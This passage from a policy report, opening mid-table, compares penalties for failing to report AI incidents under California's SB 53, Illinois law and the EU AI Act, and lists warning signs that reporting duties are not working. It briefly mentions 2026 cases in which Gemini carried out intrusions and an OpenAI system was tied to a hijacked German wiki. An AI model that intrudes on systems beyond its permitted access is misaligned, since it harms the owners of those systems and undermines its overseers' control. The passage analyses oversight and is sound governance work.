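| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation; $3 million for later ones | None; in force from 1 January 2027 |
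| European Union: AI Act | 3 per cent of yearly sales | Requests for information; formal proceedings possible |

Large frontier developers have revenue of more than $500 million, so the European maximum of 3 per cent would be more than $15 million for any of them, or more than 15 times California's maximum. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the European maximum would be $150 million, while California's would still be $1 million, which is probably far too little to deter concealment. SB 53's civil penalty also applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must report incidents too, but SB 53 sets no fine for those that don't.

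A ceiling per violation may also leave a company with little financial reason to report once it has missed the deadline. If a court treated one missing report as one violation, a company that was a day late could owe as much as one that never reported. SB 53 does tie the amount to the severity of the violation, and a court could take a long silence into account. A fine that grew every day, as in Representative Moran's bill, would deal with the problem more reliably.

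Regulators have had very little to enforce so far because the state laws define a reportable incident narrowly. Fischer and Presta note that companies also mostly escape responsibility under the federal computer crime statute, which requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, because nobody intended it in these incidents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the company's safeguards, not a missed report.

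### Signs that a duty is failing

If a regulator issues few fines, companies might be complying, or nobody might be checking. The pattern of reports is better evidence of which is true, although any warning sign in it can have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What the regulator should check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody files any reports | Nothing reportable has happened | Incidents disclosed by victims, researchers and other governments |
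| Companies report only trivial problems | They are being cautious | Their lists of tests and unresolved findings |
| Reports follow press enquiries | The company was about to report anyway | The date of the first internal warning |
| One company reports often and a similar rival never does | The rival's models are safer | How much each company tests and monitors |
| Companies run fewer tests once the duty takes effect | Better tests have replaced old ones | What the abandoned tests used to find |
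| Outside evaluators find dangers that reports left out | The company read an unclear rule differently | Whether it happens again after the regulator clarifies the rule |

Some of these signs appeared in 2026. Google told the public about Gemini's intrusions after a newspaper enquiry. Euractiv reported in mid-September that OpenAI had not told the AI Office about the hijacked German wiki, so the company apparently filed its report after the press coverage. The Commission had warned developers earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously.

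If California's first annual summary lists no incidents, the most likely reason is that SB 53 requires so few reports, and the state will have learned almost nothing about whether companies would file them when required.
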